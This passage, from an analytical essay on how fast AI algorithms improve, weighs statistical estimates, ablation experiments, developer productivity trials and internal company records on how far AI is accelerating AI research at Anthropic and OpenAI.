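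The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average using Scher's own weights falls by a factor of about 60. The individual lines range from a factor of 2 a year to about 30,000, and some go through only two models. Ho and his co-authors used a similar method to check their main results in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. They got a median of about 10 and a range of 2 to 400, but considered this method less reliable than their main one. Scher's overall guess, which takes other studies into account, is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

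Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 40 each year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to run despite its smaller size. This offsets some of the saving in training compute, which matters if chips for serving users are scarce.

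### A hundredfold fall in compute

The practical difference between these rates is easiest to see in the time they imply for the compute needed to match an ability to fall 100-fold:

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

| Assumed rate | Source of the rate | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| halving every 8 months | Ho and colleagues | 4.4 years |
| 3 times a year | Gundlach and colleagues (inference) | 4.2 years |
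| 6 times a year | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years |
| 16 times a year | MIRI, median | 1.7 years |
| 60 times a year | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years |

A hundredth of the training compute for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is close to Epoch AI's estimate for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours, which an organisation with a thousand H100s could complete in about three months. If reaching Grok 4's ability took 100 times less compute, such an organisation could train its own equivalent. That would be possible by late August 2026 at the fastest rate in the table, but only at the end of 2029 at the slowest.

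Governments that regulate by training compute would face the same range of dates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could restrain advanced AI, notes that any threshold for monitoring training runs must fall as methods improve. The calculation gives only the date when the compute becomes affordable. A rival must still learn the methods and build the model, so observed delays between rival releases are a separate kind of evidence.

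### The frontier and the models behind it

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different groups of models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) show that estimates can differ widely even within one dataset. They analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5-fold a year when measured between the midpoints of those parts.

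The best models improved mainly because they used more compute. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, and it explains 80–90% of the performance of the top models. But the compute needed by the smallest model able to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and close to 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers.

Part of this gap comes from selection. Among models from the same company and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Picking the most efficient model at each date also selects for lucky training runs, models specialised for the test, and errors in the compute estimates. As more models come out each year, the record would keep improving even if the average model's methods did not.

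Estimates of algorithmic progress can also be inflated if the first model to reach a given level used far more compute than it needed. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 244-million-fold improvement. Inefficient early models probably don't explain most of Scher's result, however. Excluding Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold a year and leaves the median at 16-fold.

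Catch-up progress is the better guide to how soon more developers could train a model with a known ability, but a poor guide to how fast new abilities would appear if the leading companies stopped adding chips. Even for existing abilities, the gains vary by subject. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that the best 2% of open-weight models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, this score hardly changed on four of six benchmarks but kept rising in mathematics. This is some evidence against very fast progress in every subject. But they compared periods only about three months apart, and if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would fall by only about a quarter in that time.

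### Training data, copying and contaminated tests

Ho's best guess of 10 times a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs are too similar for algorithms alone to plausibly explain such a gain. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of it came from developers replacing raw web pages with carefully chosen, expert-written or AI-generated material. Llama 2 may well be better than Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on that. Companies spend heavily on the newer material, and Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, at around $1 billion each.

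Distillation, or training a model to imitate a stronger one, can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and co-authors excluded distilled models from their main estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper for this reason, though including them lowered it only from 6 to about 5 times a year. They could not always tell which models were distilled, so the small change is weak evidence that distillation matters little.

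Scher's choice to include distilled models is reasonable for measuring catch-up, because a rival that can buy access to a stronger model saves compute by copying it. These savings aren't available to a company trying to build the most capable model in the world, since it has no stronger model to copy.

Models may also do well on benchmarks because the questions leaked into their training data, or because developers trained specifically for those tests. Either would make newer models look more efficient than they are. To check, Ho and co-authors compared benchmarks that AI companies mention in their announcements with ones that they don't. Models did slightly better on the advertised benchmarks, by about two months' worth of progress, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

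### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, that the familiar estimates of three- or fourfold algorithmic progress a year cover several unrelated things. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Byrnes counts better data, software tuned to particular chips, and techniques for handling long texts separately. Reasoning and similar advances change what a model can do, and Byrnes doubts they can be usefully expressed as a saving in compute.

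Byrnes's main objection to the 8-month figure is that some innovations help large models more than small ones. Suppose the transformer was 10 times as efficient as the older design at the scale of 2018 and 100 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A company that switched in 2018 and then did nothing but buy chips would appear to have made another tenfold algorithmic gain by 2025, about 40% a year. Experiments support this objection. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran small-scale tests and could account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain.

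This makes it harder to separate the effects of computing power and algorithms. If much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at larger and larger scale, progress would slow when training compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and add that with a fixed supply of chips, even much better algorithms might eventually stop raising ability. Companies might respond by looking for methods that work well at small scale, as university laboratories already do. The leading companies have not yet had to do this, so there is no record of how much they would find.

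Byrnes also suspects double-counting in the guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress raises efficiency about fourfold a year. For example, a company's chips might work at 60% of their theoretical speed. When the company buys more, the larger network causes delays, and the figure drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The company could see this recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips would count part of their work twice by adding that gain. Byrnes is speculating about what Amodei meant and admits to having no experience of training language models.

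As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes roughly divides the drop into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips and 8-fold from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the cost fell 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is well below most of the other estimates. But GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards, and prices fell most slowly for the lowest scores in *The Price of Progress*, so the rate for more capable models could be higher.

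### The acceleration of 2024

All of these estimates are averages, and the pace may have changed. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the record scores on its capabilities index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, growth rose on 8 April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% interval for the increase runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The faster pace seems to have lasted, since the record rose about 12 points in ten months, from 154 in November 2025 to 166 by mid-September 2026.

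Two lines fit the data better than one in most resamplings, but there are only 17 record-setting models, and Epoch AI did not test whether a smooth curve fits better than two lines. Ho and co-authors found a similar bend with almost the same method in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, but the method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. METR's time horizons also grew faster from 2024, which makes a false positive less likely.

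Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and to greater use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. The dates fit this only loosely, because the 90% interval for the start of the acceleration runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, three weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The index also rises when companies use more compute, so its faster growth does not by itself prove that algorithms improved faster. But Ho and colleagues based their 8-month estimate on data that end in 2023, so if better methods did cause the acceleration, that estimate is too slow for the models companies are building now.

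## Controlled experiments on research speed

An experiment can avoid the selection bias that Whitfill pointed out in the statistical estimates by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Researchers have run such experiments on the design of small language models, on training data and on programmers' use of AI tools. The results concern how quickly a laboratory can develop models for its own use, and none of the experiments measured public release or wide use.

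### Removing innovations from a small model

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012–2023. They ran ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one modern component at a time for an alternative and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

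| Modern component | Its job | Alternative | Compute saved by the modern version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range | normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | sets the size of each adjustment to the weights | plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | marks the order of the tokens | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
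| SwiGLU activation | transforms signals inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | older schedules | under 1.05× |

These savings overlap. When the team reverted four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold (or 2.7-fold by another reading of the training curves), less than the 3.55-fold loss predicted by multiplying the separate results. The team also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplication.

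Some improvements are hard to test on such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other papers. They assumed gains of 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total still came to only about 76-fold.

### Two changes that matter more at scale

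The missing gains could come from inventions that save more compute in larger training runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design they fitted a curve to the best results:

loss = 1.9 + A / compute^α

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α, which sets how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these exponents, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time compute grows tenfold. A Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, so those components made little difference to scaling.

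Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, gives even an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM.

The other change whose benefit grew with scale corrected how developers divided compute between model size and data. Under the 2020 Kaplan scaling recipe, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. The 2022 Chinchilla recipe increases both about 3.2-fold. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without running an experiment, that the switch gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets.

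They put the remaining improvements at 2.6-fold, which makes the reconstructed total:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360-fold

Because the factors multiply, their contributions are best compared in doublings. A 3,360-fold gain is 11.7 doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes account for about 10.4 of them, or 88%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the gap.

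The 88% depends on a long extrapolation. The training runs reached about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by a factor of roughly 100,000. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two algorithmic changes still supplied most of it. A more serious risk is that the LSTM was poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might bring the LSTM closer to the Transformer. It is also unclear how many developers followed the Kaplan recipe.

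### What a halt in compute growth would do

If the extrapolation is roughly right, it supports Byrnes's point that old inventions can look like new progress when companies use them at larger scale. A modern mixture-of-experts Transformer would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, only because training budgets grew about fourfold a year. Its advantage over an ordinary modern Transformer would stay at 2-fold, with no yearly improvement. The apparent gains over the LSTM would end once training budgets stopped growing.

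Gundlach and colleagues add that a shortage of compute could hide new inventions, because a method that is valuable at large scale may look modest in a small test. Their own experiments are mixed evidence for this. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2017, and even at that scale the Transformer was clearly better and its curve visibly steeper. A small laboratory could have spotted this, although Gundlach's team had the advantage of knowing where to look. The Kaplan recipe, however, was based partly on models that were too small, and following it wasted more compute as budgets grew. Small experiments can therefore identify a better design and still mislead a company about how to scale it.

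### Separating data from model design

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied the training data, which the ablations had held fixed. They collected a representative open model recipe and a public collection of training text for each stage between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

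At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and switching from the GPT-2 recipe to the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gains would give 44-fold, but the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the ablations, combining separately measured improvements overstates the total.

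The result supports Millidge's argument that data drove most algorithmic progress, at least for small models. Patel and Han doubt that it carries over fully to large ones. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes in model design also help keep large training runs from failing, which doesn't benefit small runs. The experiment also didn't cover AI-generated text or material written by paid experts.

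If better data matters this much, compute may be less of an obstacle to automated research than the LSTM comparison suggests. Testing a new filter on a small model takes little compute, so an AI system could run many such tests. But most of the collections were selected from the same web scrape, and there is a limit to how much selecting from it can help.

### Training races on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes close to an experiment with fixed compute. Since 2024, entrants have competed to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a target loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Everyone uses the same training text, and each record comes with its code and training log.

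An entrant can win by using fewer operations or by doing the same operations faster. A run that needs 10¹⁸ FLOP takes 500 seconds on chips that do 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. An optimiser that halves the operations cuts the run to 250 seconds, and so does software that keeps the chips twice as busy. Only the first improvement counts as algorithmic progress in estimates based on FLOP. The second is limited because chips cannot be busy more than 100% of the time.

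Nearly all of the contest's gains came from using fewer operations. Other improvements shortened the runs by a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026, and changes to the model's design contributed more than any other category. These divisions are approximate because they rely on AI models' readings of the logs. The contest also started from well-optimised software. In a breakdown of GPT-2's training cost like Byrnes's, but for 2019 to 2024 only, software that used the chips better accounts for a little over a twofold improvement, though the inputs are so uncertain that it could have contributed almost nothing.

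With data held fixed, the operations needed fell about 1.6-fold a year from GPT-2 in 2019 to the 2026 records, or roughly 30-fold in all. The LSTM experiments imply almost the same yearly rate for models of this size between 2012 and 2023. The agreement is partly luck, because for 2019–2023, the only years both cover, the experiments predict a 2.9-fold gain while the contest's history implies a 6.8-fold gain.

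The speedrun shows that people can keep finding improvements without larger training runs, and the pace has recently picked up. It is weaker evidence about how research would go with little compute overall, because entrants borrow methods from well-equipped laboratories and each run is short enough to allow many attempts. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, acknowledges that some winning tricks work only at this size.

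### Trials with software developers

The experiments above concern methods and compute, while METR has tested labour by measuring whether AI tools help programmers finish their work sooner. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When allowed to use AI, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

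Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since the tools date from February to June 2025 and the participants knew their code unusually well. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times remains a reason to be cautious about surveys of AI's effect on productivity.

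METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the following February that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include zero.

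METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has three jobs that each take ten hours without AI. AI doesn't help with two of them but cuts the third to one hour, so the total falls by 30%, from 30 hours to 21. If the developer keeps the third job out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

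METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so the hours they reported for each task are hard to interpret. Selection also affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

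An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and people. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%. This illustrates how far selection might move the result, but the correction relies on guesses about work that nobody measured.

METR has considered paying more for short, intensive trials, setting the tasks itself, or assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last option would prevent people from holding back particular tasks but would drive away even more of those who dislike working without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling on the subject, but no new developer trial. Survey respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast and their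 work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* uses company records and interviews as evidence on research itself.

Even a perfect trial of programmers would leave the effect on research speed unclear. In a hypothetical project with five weeks of coding followed by five weeks of waiting for experiments, cutting the coding time by 18% would shorten the project by 9%, and instant coding would only halve it.

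### Experiments on compute budgets

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill propose testing the effect of compute directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much algorithmic progress each group makes. They also want experiments on how much of past progress came from data, and on how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

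Their calculations show why the budget experiment matters. If the supply of compute is fixed and compute has a weight of about two thirds in a Cobb-Douglas function, λ/β would have to exceed 3 for progress to keep accelerating. All of their central estimates are below 3.

Patel and Han have since run a small version of the data experiment, and the LSTM comparison partly addresses the question about scale. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned compute budgets to human researchers. The closest substitutes use AI agents instead.

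*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a small test in which OpenAI's Codex agent worked on eight research topics, three times each, using H100 chips instead of slower A6000s. The average review score of the resulting papers fell from 4.51 on the A6000s to 4.26 on the H100s, and the researchers concluded that poor experimental design was the limit, not compute. That may be true of this agent, but 24 runs are few, and the score rated whole papers, not algorithmic progress. A researcher who designs better experiments might gain a lot from faster chips.

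By contrast, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that coding agents that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs even when the agent and model were the same. But the agents chose how much compute to use, so some may have used more because their search was already going well. Assigning budgets at random would remove this ambiguity.

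A controlled experiment on research speed that ignored wasted computing time could make poor scheduling look like a shortage of compute. *ComputeWise* (2026) tracked agents on nine research tasks, using a simulated chip that replayed recorded jobs. The chip spent 52% of its time on necessary work and 22% on unnecessary work, and was idle for the other 26%. The study deliberately used tasks on which waste persisted, so these shares are not typical, but agents this wasteful could run more useful experiments without more chips.

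The tools for a better trial now exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is a software environment in which an AI agent uses a single budget to generate data, train models and test them. The experimenter can change that budget without changing anything else. An experimenter could also keep the budget fixed and increase the number of agents. Ten times the labour is enough for high and low elasticities of substitution to imply clearly different speeds, so a fairly small trial could distinguish between them if the agents coordinated well.

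Such a trial would answer the question only for small models. Ho and Whitfill concede that testing whether new methods work at the frontier requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

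## Records from inside AI companies

The few companies that can afford frontier training runs keep records of what their staff, AI agents and chips do. In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers examine some of its records, and OpenAI published some of its own. These records are mainly about how soon a company gets a better model for its own use, rather than about public release or wide use.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

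From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had a small team inside Anthropic, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

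METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

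The unreleased models affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest of them. From public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old pace.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to the acceleration's start in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind it, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence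 had several plausible interpretations.

Redactions can also change the impression a report gives. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

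To double overall progress, AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as fast. By Greenblatt's figures, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes about 5.3 times the labour if research compute doesn't increase. Cotra (2026) makes a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and gets a range of 4 to 9. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the figure may now be about 10 because researchers have used up the easier ideas sooner.

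Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, but METR's developer trials give reason to doubt such reports. METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers unusually large amounts of compute, which would have reduced their need for help from AI, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company can also accelerate by using compute to run more experiments.

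The reply uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. The benefit of one more chip is then proportional to (labour ÷ compute)^0.55. If AI doubles effective labour, the next chip is worth 46% more because there are more ideas to test. At a constant price per chip, the company should keep adding chips until research compute has also doubled.

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company responds with four times the research compute:

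4^0.55 × 4^0.45 ≈ 2.14 × 1.87 = 4

Fourfold progress is two doublings, of which labour supplies 55% and compute 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI gives:

AI's own contribution = 0.80 × 0.55 = 44%
extra research compute = 0.80 × 0.45 = 36%

The other 20% remains unexplained. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the reply, gives the same figures.

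METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI also indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. The 44% is the part that would remain if research compute could not grow in response. That figure would matter to a government trying to slow AI research by limiting compute, and Tadepalli draws that policy conclusion.

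The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the doubling plausibly comes from automated research rather than more compute or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra believes it already has.

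Tadepalli's result depends heavily on the assumption that chip prices stay constant. If each extra chip costs more than the last, the company adds fewer of them and AI accounts for more of the combined gain. In the same formula, AI's share is 1 − 0.45/(1 + m), where the cost of an extra chip rises by a factor of 2^m when research compute doubles.

| Rise in the cost of an extra chip per doubling of research compute | AI's share of the gain from AI and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration, if 20% has other causes |
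|---|---|---|
| none | 55% | 44% |
| 30% | 67% | 54% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |
| so steep that the company adds none | 100% | 80% |

The claim that AI's share of the whole is "under half" holds only if the cost rises by less than about 15% per doubling, which is a small increase. Barlark reports that, in the reply, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold per doubling, but that calculation attributes the entire remainder to compute.

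If labour and compute complement each other, researchers can do less without extra experiments, which would support Tadepalli's position. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

### How companies divide their compute

Testing the reply requires figures for research compute, which companies rarely publish. Epoch AI worked out Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports of the company's projections. Longterm Wiki summarises an Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024, also drawn from press reports. The figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are firmer because they come from documents the companies published when they went public.

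| Company and period | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Research and training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 71% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments. On that estimate, the company spent about $4.5 billion on compute for experiments, $0.5 billion on final training runs and $2 billion on serving users. OpenAI evidently found the experiments valuable, which fits the view that compute limits research. But these figures don't show whether an extra chip would have helped more than an extra researcher.

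Spending on staff can be used to roughly check the exponents. A company whose output follows a Cobb-Douglas formula, and which spends efficiently, divides its budget between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.9 billion on staff and other costs and $4.1 billion on research and training compute. Labour's exponent would then be 0.41 or lower, and AI's share in the reply would fall from 44% to about 33%. But some of the compute spending went on final training runs, which the formula doesn't cover, and a growing company may buy compute for projects it hasn't staffed yet.

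### Whether research compute rose enough

Anthropic's total compute bill rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Its computing power has grown faster because chips have improved, increasing about fourfold a year to the equivalent of some 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic's quarterly bill was about $3 billion at the start of 2026.

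The bill rose from $3 billion to nearly $10 billion in two quarters, whereas the long-run trend would only have doubled it. This supports the direction of Tadepalli's assumption, but the size of the response is harder to believe.

Doubling overall progress in the way Tadepalli describes would require both labour and research compute to be about 2.5 times their expected levels. Anthropic spent about $1 billion a quarter on research and training compute in 2025. At fourfold growth a year, this would have reached nearly $5 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Two and a half times that is about $12 billion, more than the company's entire compute bill, which also covers serving customers.

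If research and training kept the 60% share they had in 2025, they received about $6 billion, or 1.2 times the trend. Extra compute would then account for only about a tenth of the algorithmic speed-up, and AI could have supplied most of the rest. These calculations mix press reports with estimates and assume that research compute would have grown fourfold without help from AI. If Anthropic would otherwise have slowed its purchases, extra compute explains more of the speed-up. But on current figures, a full proportional response looks unlikely, and the split in the reply probably understates AI's contribution.

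Customer demand is a likely reason for a smaller response. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A chip running an experiment can't serve a paying customer at the same time, so the experiment's cost includes the lost sale. In Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a source says that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

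The market price of an hour on a chip also rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, possibly at a large premium. Other buyers caused part of the price increase, so it can't be treated directly as a row in the table above. Even so, it seems wrong to assume a constant cost.

Slow reallocation is a weaker objection to Tadepalli, since OpenAI's records suggest that laboratories can move research compute within days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but staff offset about 85% of the fall by using more chips for other models. Moving chips between research projects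 is easier than taking them from customers, but the episode makes it implausible that Anthropic needed a year to respond.

The same OpenAI report shows that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as researchers used coding agents more, but the company's available compute had also grown significantly. Because agent use and compute grew at the same time, these records can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how laboratories allocate compute. A series of such figures from before and after October 2025 would test Tadepalli's assumption much better than total spending does.

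### What companies count

Companies have better records of code than of research progress. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its projects in May 2026. By September, Claude's share was over 90%, according to a securities filing described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). These shares don't measure how much work people did to specify, check and correct the code.

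The amount of code per engineer has also risen sharply. In the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the average for 2021–2024, and by the third quarter, according to the filing, it was over 45 times the 2024 level. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic concedes that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that an eightfold increase would still make researchers more than twice as productive if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. When code takes less effort to produce, engineers are likely to write many programs that were not worth writing before, so the average line is probably worth less.

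A more relevant measure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so errors in their judgement could affect the trend. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% took no human time and AI did nothing for the remaining 74%, staff would finish the same work only 1.35 times as fast. A fivefold gain in labour would have to come mostly from AI's help with work that people still lead.

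By OpenAI's count, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day on agents by mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that this spending had recently been doubling about once a month. A year at that rate would multiply it by about 4,000, so limits on compute or money would soon stop the trend if nothing else did.

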